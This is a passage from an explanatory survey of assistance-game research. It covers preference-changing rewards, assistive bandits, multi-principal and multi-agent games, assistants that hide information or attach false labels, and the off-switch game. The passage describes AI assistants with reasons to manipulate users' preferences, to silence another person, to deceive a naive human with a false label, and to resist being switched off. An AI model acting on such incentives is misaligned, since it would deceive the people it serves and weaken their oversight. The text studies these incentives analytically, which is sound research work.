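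Here the human's reward may change, and the assistant may cause the change, whereas in the earlier heroin model the reward was fixed and the assistant inferred it incorrectly.

### A model in which preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the reward parameter can change at every step. The transition probabilities become

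$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the assistant's action $a_t$ can affect both the world and the person. The parameter $\theta_t$ stands for everything in her mind that affects how she rates an outcome, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all the possible reward functions and how they change. It has nothing to infer, so better learning can't solve the problems that remain.

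In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions, whether they are taken while he is a conspiracy theorist or while he is in his natural state.

| | The assistant shows conspiracy theories | The assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
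| Rating by natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Rating by influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, the assistant acts ten times, and Bob rates each action by the preferences he has at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while doing nothing gives 100. The assistant therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it acted only twice, it would leave him alone, because influencing him would give 0 and doing nothing would give 20. With three or more actions, influencing him gives the higher total.

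If the initial Bob rates all ten actions, influencing him gets a total reward of −1,000 and doing nothing gets 100, so the assistant does nothing. If the final Bob rates them, influencing him gets 1,000. Influence is then the better choice even with a single step, because the Bob who results from that step approves of it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how they differ. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

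| Whose rating counts | What the assistant does to Bob, who starts natural | What it does to Derek, who starts ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| The current self | turns him into a conspiracy theorist | leaves him alone |
| The final self | turns him into a conspiracy theorist | pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| The initial self | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| The selves he would have had without the assistant | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
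| The current self, with a ban on influencing him | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| The current self, looking only one step ahead | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| One self that the designer picks | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Every possible self, each with a veto | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

The first two objectives give the assistant a reason to change the person into someone who gives higher ratings. For the current-self objective, Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible reward functions and can change from the first to the second but not back. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change always scores better on this objective when the horizon is long enough. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close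 to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Shortening the assistant's planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. In another of their examples, clickbait raises a user's reward now but leaves him disillusioned afterwards. An assistant that looks only one step ahead shows him the clickbait, which an assistant that looks further ahead mostly avoids.

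Rating everything by the initial self isn't necessarily safe, even though the assistant gains nothing from what a later self thinks. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, and if he somehow recovered, it would convert him back over his objections. With the same objective, the assistant changes Derek instead of preserving him, serving his ambition by making him someone who rates his life at −10 at every step.

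Only the objective with an explicit ban rules out all influence, meaning any change from how the person's reward function would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. The veto objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is less strict. It allows a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction. From those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. For example, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. The assistant can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units instead of two and drinks two instead of one. Every possible Charlie accepts this, so the veto objective allows it, though Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether it should. In Bob's case, the veto objective allows only inaction, because his natural self rates every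 other policy lower.

Someone who favours the current-self objective could reply that Bob's ratings are wrong. If natural Bob really minds becoming a conspiracy theorist for nine steps, he should rate the first step below −800, and the assistant would then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets natural Bob choose his rating strategically. Influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could go on adjusting them forever. The objective makes sense only if the ratings of different selves are on a common scale, and the model does not provide one.

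Their most damaging example applies Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates it at 100. One could argue that the trainer should side with energised Diana, even though the nudge is paternalistic, but few people would side with influenced Bob. Since the two models are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the mathematics can treat them differently. The same problem arises with strawberries and heroin, which people would also judge differently despite the identical mathematics.

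A critic can object that the models leave out whatever makes the cases different, and that a complete model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but think that nobody could elicit all the morally relevant detail in practice. They rightly don't infer that every assistant must fail, and they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

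### What happens to the proof against rigging

The proof that no policy can shift the assistant's expected posterior relies on θ being unable to respond to the assistant's actions. If θ can move, the assistant's forecast of the next value is

$$P(\theta_{t+1} = \theta' \mid h, a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta, h, a)\, P(\theta_t = \theta \mid h)$$

and the right-hand side depends on $a$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the person likes strawberries. Persuading her to try them would win over 80% of the people who dislike them and put nobody off. If it leaves her alone, the probability that she will like them stays at 0.1. If it persuades her, the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The assistant has moved its own expected belief about her tastes, using Bayes' rule and a correct model throughout.

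The assistant's belief about what she liked *before* the persuasion still averages 0.1, as the proof requires. Whether it has a reason to steer her therefore depends on which θ determines the reward. If her current θ does, the policy affects the weights on the different reward functions, and the learning process is riggable, as in the example of the child who chooses which parent to ask.

A designer could restore the proof by treating the person's current tastes $\theta_t$ as part of the state of the world and adding a hidden parameter φ that never changes. φ determines a reward function over whole histories, including the changes in her tastes. This function might reward a taste that she acquired by trying a food and penalize one that she acquired from a drug. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed reward, provided the state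 records everything that has happened so far. An assistance game with φ as the unknown reward parameter then meets the conditions of the proof, so no policy can shift the expected posterior over φ.

This assumes that the person has a single settled view of how she should change, and that the assistant can't also alter that view. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a uniquely correct way to weigh a person's selves. A third assumption is that behaviour reveals φ. Influenced Bob will sincerely say that he is glad about what happened to him, so the human model has to specify how much weight his testimony gets relative to natural Bob's.

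Even with all this, the protection depends on the content of φ. If only the current self's rating matters under φ, an assistant that is certain of φ will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist without rigging anything. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign values to changes from one reward function to another, which might capture when influence is legitimate, but leave this for later work.

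### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Some apparent changes of preference are discoveries. For example, a person might learn that she would have enjoyed strawberries all along. In that case θ never changed and the proof applies as it stands, although the human doesn't know θ at the start, as she does in the basic game.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown average payoff, and a player learns about an arm only by pulling it. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

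Helping someone who already knows what she likes is easy, even if she makes mistakes. As long as she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same robot can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. She suggests the second arm first, and it gives nothing. From then on she suggests the safe arm, because it has the better record. If the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it pulls the safe arm in every later round, and the pair gets 0.3 less per round on average than the second arm would give.

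Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot avoids this trap. It pulls every arm occasionally, and less often over time, but otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most. If she suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other, the average loss per round goes to zero. So a good assistant sometimes gives her things she didn't ask for, so she can find out whether she likes them. In a variant where the robot must choose between acting and letting her act, trained robots learned to do this without anyone programming it. They explored on her behalf, watched what she chose, and then used what they had learned.

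The main result is that a person who learns better alone isn't always easier to help. In a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, the person repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches at random after a reward of 0. Someone using it alone never stops pulling worse arms some of the time. But a robot can infer from each suggestion exactly what reward the last pull gave, so it can follow the best possible bandit strategy itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted pair's total reward was on average 3.5 lower than it would have been from always pulling the best arm. The shortfall for the best unassisted strategy was 3.2, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small gap to imperfect training of the robot.

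These gains depend on the robot modeling the human as still learning her preferences. A robot trained to assist someone who already knows her preferences left four of the five kinds of simulated learner worse off than they were with no help. For a learner who usually picks the option with the best record, the correct model raised the total payoff by about 2.1 and the wrong one lowered it by about 4. All the learners were simple programs, so the size of the effect in real people is unknown.

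The bandit model explains why an assistant may be right to push strawberries, but we can't use it to establish whether the person discovered that she likes them or her preferences changed. She might ask for more in either case. If a robot using this model gave someone heroin and she then asked for more, it would conclude that she had always liked heroin and had only now found out.

### Several people with one assistant

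A single human in an assistance game has no reason to mislead the robot, because the human and the robot share the same reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies one robot serving several people, each with her own fixed reward function. The people first demonstrate what they want, and the robot then acts to maximise some combination of their rewards, usually the sum. Each person cares only about her own reward, so she may gain by demonstrating something other than what she wants.

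The simplest way for one person to skew what the robot learns is to exaggerate. Suppose the robot copies the average of two demonstrations. Ann wants it to spend 60% of its time on a task, and Ben demonstrates 20%. If Ann demonstrates 60%, the robot settles on 40%. If she demonstrates 100%, it settles on the 60% she wanted. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that exaggeration also works on a widely used family of algorithms that learn by matching features of demonstrations. With $N$ people, she aims for a demonstration whose features equal $N$ times her ideal average minus the total of everyone else's, and a computer can quickly find the closest feasible one. They compare this to the pranksters who, in 2016, took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages.

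A better algorithm can't remove the problem altogether. Both papers apply Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. A method is straightforward if each person has one strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. If the people giving demonstrations care little about the demonstrations themselves, every straightforward method without randomness either limits the robot to two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. Allowing randomness adds only mixtures of similarly restrictive methods.

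The theorem matters less when a demonstration has real consequences for the person who gives it. Suppose each person makes a single choice with whole-number rewards no greater than $M$, and her own choice counts β times as much to her as the robot's later action. She loses at least β by choosing anything other than her favourite, and can gain at most $M$ by changing the robot's action. If β is greater than $M$, she does best to be honest under any method. A designer could therefore have the robot learn from people doing work they care about, instead of from demonstrations made only for its benefit. A smaller β gives only partial protection against manipulation. With three voters and three options, voting by demonstration reduces the share of preferences that give a voter reason to manipulate, though the two papers' figures for the reduction don't appear to match.

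Even honest choices don't tell the robot how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose two people choose A and one chooses B. If the first two barely prefer A and the third cares only about B, then B gives the higher total reward. If the first two care only about A, then A does, but the robot sees the same choices in both cases. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches perfectly rational people for a while and then commits to one option can keep losing a constant amount of reward every round, which never happens with one person. They also describe a method that gives people a reason to reveal their full ranking of the options. This limits the worst-case loss but doesn't eliminate it, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels.

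None of this is rigging by the robot. The people themselves are withholding or distorting the evidence.

### Several people, each with an assistant

Assistants can also interfere with one another's evidence. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a game set in a pandemic, in which two people, each with her own assistant, want different proportions of two types of vaccine. Each person states her preference, everyone sees both statements, and the assistants then make the vaccines. One assistant can poison the other assistant's human so that she says nothing. Her assistant then has to act without learning what she wants, and the assistant that poisoned her gains if the resulting mix of vaccines suits its own human better.

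The proof against rigging doesn't prevent this, because the poisoner stops another assistant from learning without pushing anyone's expected posterior in a chosen direction. If the victim's assistant knows about the poison, it correctly treats her silence as uninformative and keeps its prior. The poisoner has a motive because the two assistants maximise different rewards.

Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what she wants, her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences. He adds that this holds even if no manipulation happens, as long as an observer can't tell whether it has. A Bayesian observer may still learn something from her behaviour. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either vaccine, and there is a 50% chance that someone is making her say "type 1". If she says "type 1", the probability that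 she wants it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if she says "type 2", she certainly means it.

As a remedy, Ward proposes a shared value prior: each assistant assumes that different people want similar things. What the other person says is then evidence about what the assistant's own human wants, so the assistant has a reason to listen. It will not poison the other person if hearing her is worth more than silencing her. Ward acknowledges that the assumption may be false, and that an assistant that values her answers might interrogate her to get more of them.

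In a comment on the post, Shah asked whether this was a temporary solution at best, since once the assistant has learned all it can about its own human's reward, it has no more use for the other person's statements and will start to manipulate her. Ward agreed that this was a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling the human as uncertain too or by letting preferences change over time. Changing preferences would give the assistant a continuing reason to listen, but if its actions can affect those changes, it may also have a reason to influence its own human.

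## A filtered list of software versions: when a well-meaning assistant hides information

In Ward's pandemic game, an assistant poisons another assistant's human because the two assistants maximise different rewards. An assistant with exactly the same reward as its human can also have a reason to keep information from her. Emmons and colleagues give three such reasons. Hiding something can communicate what the assistant knows, reveal what the human wants, or make her decision easier. Their assistants are optimal, so they hide information for the human's benefit, as measured by the game's reward.

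### What each player sees

In the basic assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world, and the human also sees θ. A partially observable assistance game gives each player separate observations instead. After every step, the rule

$$O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$$

gives the probability that the human observes $o^H$ and the assistant observes $o^A$, given the new state $s'$ and the actions they took. The assistant can therefore know facts about the world that the human doesn't. Its action also appears in the rule, so it can change what she sees without changing anything else.

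These games are much harder to solve. The general problem is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can find optimal policy pairs quickly in every case as the games grow. Partial observation also affects both shutdown and training on human feedback. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, covers both topics along with hidden information, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study shutdown in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

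To define hiding, Emmons and colleagues compare what the human sees with what she could have seen. A signal has some probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s)$ over observations in each state $s$. Another signal $\hat{P}$ is at most as informative as $P$ if there is a function $F$, possibly with some randomness in it, such that for every state

$$X \sim P(\cdot \mid s) \;\Rightarrow\; F(X) \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s)$$

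Someone who has $X$ could then produce the other signal without knowing the state. A thermometer is more informative than a light that comes on above 20 degrees, because anyone who reads the thermometer knows whether the light is on. We can't rank a thermometer and a barometer, because we can't work out either reading from the other.

An assistant's action interferes with observation if an otherwise equivalent action would give the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever she does. Because the definition compares only otherwise equivalent actions, it excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as when an assistant is too busy repairing a server to write a report about it.

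The definition doesn't account for what the human already knows. Hiding the operating system's version from someone who saw it a minute ago counts as interference. If the assistant can't show her both the version number again and a useful new fact, it can choose the version number without interfering under the definition. Emmons and colleagues consider these flaws minor because none of their examples involves repeated information.

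### An optimal assistant that reports failures

An assistant is installing CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human sees a success or failure message only if the assistant turns logging on first. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Not running it is worth 0.

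Without a message, running the experiment is worth $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(-2) = -0.5$, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a message, she runs it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and lets her see the failures. A system trained to win people's approval may have the opposite incentive, since an error message can lower its rating.

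Leaving logging off would count as interference here, even though it was the default. Emmons and colleagues prove that if an assistant has no private information, meaning that everything it observes can be worked out from what the human observes, then at least one optimal policy pair contains no interfering action.

The proof starts with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant interferes, and replaces each interfering action with the one that gives the human the fuller view. The human then applies the function $F$ to what she sees, which reduces it to what she would have seen under the old policy, and acts as she would have acted then. Both players still do the same things in the world, so they earn the same reward. The human can do this only if she knows when the old policy would have interfered. She knows this because she sees everything the assistant's choices depend on.

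### Hiding versions to pass on knowledge

The proof fails when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. There are ten versions, but some are unavailable and some are incompatible with other software on the machine. She can see which versions are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can remove any versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks one, which is worth 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

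The assistant has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible actions, and only one of them, removing nothing, doesn't interfere. In the formal version of the example, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely, as long as at least one version is both. If the assistant removes nothing, the human has to guess among the available versions and is right about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, any version left on the list will work, so she always gets a reward of 1. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore includes interfering actions.

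She can do as well as possible without understanding what the assistant is doing, by taking the list at face value and picking any version on it. Emmons and colleagues call this observing naively, and define it as playing a best response to some assistant that never interferes. Because she can observe naively, the example is more realistic than one in which the two players have agreed on a secret code. But she may also conclude that the missing versions don't exist. That mistake does her no harm in this game, because she makes only one choice.

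The assistant has no reason to interfere if it can tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human everything it observes without penalty, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering action. The human must also know what the messages mean. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which she doesn't. A warehouse robot can tell that a shelf is about to give way, but its supervisor can't. She thinks the planned grasp is worth 49 on average and wouldn't step in even if the robot asked her to, so the robot avoids the penalty for asking and goes ahead, which is worth −840. If both understood a request as a warning, she would stop the grasp.

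### Single actions and whole policies

It seems odd that hiding information could help two players who want the same thing, because free evidence never lowers the expected reward for a single agent, as in the cake-or-death puzzle. Emmons and colleagues resolve this conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy.

Taken alone, the action of removing version 3 makes the list less informative, because it removes that version whether or not it is compatible, and anyone with the full list could cross it out herself. The optimal policy, however, removes version 3 only when it is incompatible. If the human knows this policy, seeing version 3 on the list tells her that it will work, which she could not have learned from the full list. The filtered list also loses information, since a missing version may be either incompatible or unavailable. Neither list can be worked out from the other, so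 the policy as a whole does not replace a more informative signal with a less informative one.

Another of their examples makes the gain clearer. By default, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has better clues about the temperature and can overwrite the number. Overwriting it even once destroys the default signal and counts as interference. But if the assistant always replaces the number with a good estimate in degrees Celsius, the human knows much more about the weather.

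A policy interferes as a whole if, at some step, another policy would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the human a strictly more informative signal. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this way. They choose, from the assistant policies that could belong to an optimal pair, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. If this policy interfered, there would be a strictly more informative policy with the same effects. That policy would also belong to an optimal pair, since the human could ignore the extra detail, but it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy.

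The theorem extends the single-agent result to two cooperating players, but it applies only to optimal pairs of policies. The human has to know the assistant's policy and respond to it as well as possible.

The same assumption explains why Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" to "deception". A human who knows the policy can treat the assistant as part of her environment and so keep her beliefs calibrated. Suppose she knows that the assistant filters the list, and she sees that version 3 is missing. The version is equally likely to be available but incompatible, compatible but unavailable, or neither available nor compatible. She should therefore think there is a one in three chance that it is available, and over many such lists the missing version will be available about a third of the time.

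Her beliefs stay calibrated even if the assistant changes its policy between games, as long as she knows the rule it follows in changing it. A calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might be following is also enough. Both conditions are weaker than knowing the policy exactly, but few users of real software would meet either.

### False labels that reveal a preference

A human who takes what she sees at face value can end up with false beliefs, and sometimes the best assistant for her relies on this. In the next example, she chooses one of two nodes, or machines, in a computing cluster. Some nodes are built for graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares a lot about which kind she gets, and she slightly prefers one make of CPU, Intel or AMD, over the other. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, but it will later have to choose between a GPU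 node and a CPU node for her.

Her own choice is worth at most 1, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the type she wants and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two nodes now on offer are both CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. If she picks her favourite, the assistant learns which make she prefers and nothing about GPUs. But the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU node, and then it learns from her choice whether she prefers CPU or GPU nodes.

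The table gives the expected rewards if all her possible preferences are equally likely. The 0.5 arises because she gets her preferred make of CPU only by luck when the label is false or when she uses her choice as a code.

| What happens when both nodes are CPU nodes | Her choice | The assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A false GPU label, and she picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
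| True labels, and she picks a node as a coded message | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True labels, and she can say what she wants | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The assistant has no private information in this game, so at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference, as the third row shows. The human could pick the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever make the nodes are. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code and she would have to ignore her preference between the nodes in front of her. They say a human acts naively if she won't give up immediate reward to send a message. In every optimal pair for this game, either the human doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes. Here the interference is in the policy as a whole as well as in the single action. A channel from the assistant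 to the human doesn't help, because the human is the one with private information.

The remedy is to let the human and the assistant send each other messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if messages are free and unlimited in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human is naive, the messages are honest and the assistant never interferes, either in single actions or in its policy as a whole. This result depends on messages being free. Asking her is worth 11 and the false label is worth 10.5, so if the time and patience a question takes reduce its value by more than 0.5, an optimal assistant with a naive human will use the false label. Emmons and colleagues say they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking every time would be cumbersome.

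None of this is rigging, because the assistant's expected posterior equals its prior. Before she chooses, it gives even odds to GPUs and CPUs. Afterwards it is certain of one or the other, each half the time. The false label doesn't bias the evidence towards either answer, and it leads the assistant to the correct one.

It is still manipulation in the everyday sense, because the assistant deceives her to get something from her that she didn't choose to give. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list four things that definitions of manipulation tend to depend on: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. The assistant in the node example has an incentive, since her response to the label leads to a higher reward. It also has intent in their sense, which requires only that the behaviour result from planning how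 to serve some objective. The influence is covert because it works only while she believes the label. The harm is less clear. She loses 0.5 on the first job and gains 5 on the later one, so she is better off by the reward function. Carroll, Chan and colleagues allow for beneficial manipulation of this kind, such as paternalistic nudges, but add that even these could be called harmful because they override a person's autonomy.

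The game can account for such an objection only if the set Θ includes it. Suppose being misled in itself lowers her reward by $c$. The false label is then worth $10.5 - c$ and true labels are worth 6, so an optimal assistant stops using false labels once $c$ is above 4.5.

The word "interference" also fits this example less well. Suppose that half of all choices are between two CPU nodes, and that the assistant always disguises one of them as a GPU node. A human who knew this would think a GPU label had an even chance of being true. Most people would say the assistant deceives the naive human, who believes the label every time and is wrong half the time.

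### The summary and the manual

In the remaining case, neither player knows anything relevant that the other doesn't, and the human's beliefs are calibrated. The assistant hides information because the human makes mistakes.

She has to run a command with one of two flags, or options. One flag is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which identifies the better flag and how much better it is, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. Showing the summary is interference under the definition. A perfectly rational human would choose the better flag after reading either one and get 4 on average.

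The human in this example is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If the two flags differ in value by $d$, she picks the better one with probability $e^{\beta d}/(e^{\beta d} + 1)$. After reading the summary, she knows only that the better flag is worth 4 on average, so the gap she sees is always 4. At $\beta = 1$, the results are as follows.

| What she has read | Gap she sees | Chance of the wrong flag | Expected reward |
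|---|---|---|---|
| The manual, when the better flag is worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| The manual, when the better flag is worth 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| The summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The manual is worth $\frac{1}{2}(6.99) + \frac{1}{2}(0.73) = 3.86$ on average, less than the summary's 3.93. The summary keeps her fairly careful in both cases, while the manual makes her slightly more careful when a lot is at stake and much less careful when little is.

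The assistant prefers the summary only when β is above about 0.77, so it would give the least rational people the manual. At $\beta = 0.5$, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Someone that unreliable makes many mistakes even with a gap of 4, so it helps her to learn when the gap is really 7. Emmons and colleagues show that this pattern is general. For small enough β, extra information never makes the human worse off. For large enough β, information that only tells her how much better the best option is makes her worse off, though the loss shrinks towards zero as she approaches perfect rationality.

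Multiplying all the rewards by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number, so for every finite β there is a game in which the optimal assistant must interfere. Better communication can't remove this incentive, because there is nothing left to communicate, and the incentive disappears only if the human plays optimally.

How far this applies to real people depends on how well the Boltzmann model describes their mistakes. The human in Emmons and colleagues' model reads both pages perfectly, although they suggest that a long manual is easier to misread. She makes mistakes only because she cares less when the gap is small. If she chose the wrong flag equally often whatever the gap, the two pages would be worth the same and the assistant would have no reason to hide the manual.

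### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also studied how much an assistant should hide when hiding has a downside. In their simulated game, the human picks one of five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. She can see one quality of each product. The assistant can see the other quality for anywhere from zero to five of them. It can't tell her what it sees, but it can hide products, which stops her from picking them. She chooses among the rest by the quality she sees, with Boltzmann errors.

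For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best to hide those with the lowest values for the quality it sees, counting a product it can't see as 0.5. Hiding a product gives the human some of the assistant's information, but it also prevents her from using what she knows about that product. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

One set of runs varied the number of products the assistant could see, with a human who always picks the best visible product. The game is simple enough to calculate the exact averages for this human, and three of the cases are shown here.

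| Products hidden | The assistant sees none | The assistant sees two | The assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant that sees nothing shouldn't hide anything, as the theorem about private information would suggest. The more it sees, the more it should hide, up to a point. Even an assistant that sees all five gains nothing by hiding four, because it then makes the choice alone, without using anything she knows.

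In the other set of runs, the assistant always saw two products, and Emmons and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 100. When β is 0.01, the human chooses almost at random, so the assistant does best to hide four of the five products. This amounts to choosing for her, even though the assistant sees less than she does. Hiding four is worth about 1.21, while her random choice among all five is worth 1. As β rises, hiding so many products does more harm than good.

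An assistant therefore needs an accurate estimate of how well the human chooses. If it sees two products and wrongly believes that she picks at random, it will hide four and leave her with 1.21, when she would have got 1.33 without its help. She may also be unable to correct the assistant, because she will pick the only product she can still see however good her judgement is.

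## The off switch: when uncertainty about the reward makes an assistant defer

A person who can't correct an assistant's mistakes may still be able to switch it off, if the assistant lets her. Most goals give a machine a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve them once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an assistant that is unsure of the reward can have a reason to leave the switch alone. Whether the human presses the switch is evidence about what she wants, and the assistant does better with that evidence.

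### Act, switch off or wait

The assistant is considering a single action, whose value to the human is $U$. She knows $U$, while the assistant has only probabilities for it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once without consulting her, which is worth $U$;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

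A rational human lets the assistant go ahead only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of $U$ or 0, whichever is larger:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The right side is the best the assistant can do without her. If $U$ could be positive or negative, the left side is strictly larger, so the assistant should wait. The gain is the value of free evidence, as in the cake-or-death puzzle, because her decision reveals the sign of $U$.

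Suppose an assistant has found a buyer for a person's old piano. In this example with invented numbers, selling it is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −12 otherwise, because she may be attached to it. Selling at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$. If the assistant waits for her decision, she allows the sale only if it is good for her, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

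An assistant that sold the piano at once would be acting without finding out whether she wants to sell. This isn't rigging its learning, because its probability that she wants to sell would stay at 0.6. The proof against rigging therefore doesn't show whether an assistant will defer.

Her decision is useful only because it depends on $U$. If lightning might disable the assistant, the assistant gains nothing by waiting for the storm to pass before selling. If its chance of surviving is $q$, waiting is worth $1.2q$, which is never more than 1.2.

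### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the sale is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1 - e) - 0.4 \times 12\,e = 6 - 10.8e$$

This exceeds 1.2 when $e$ is below about 0.44, so the assistant should defer even to someone quite unreliable. The result changes as the assistant becomes more certain that she wants to sell.

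| Probability that the sale is worth +10 | Selling at once | Waiting | Waiting is better if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | $6 - 10.8e$ | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | $9.5 - 10.1e$ | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | $9.9 - 10.02e$ | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | $10 - 10e$ | never |

An assistant that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and loses if she makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

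Real mistakes don't come at a fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that waiting beats its best alternative by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the assistant act, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow $U$. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) restates the game without requiring her mistakes to take the Boltzmann form.

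A designer could encourage deference by making the assistant very unsure of everything, but an assistant that ignores good evidence is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect for an assistant that gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants. Its reward was highest when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. More uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the reward, and the reward fell faster when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

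### Deference that runs out

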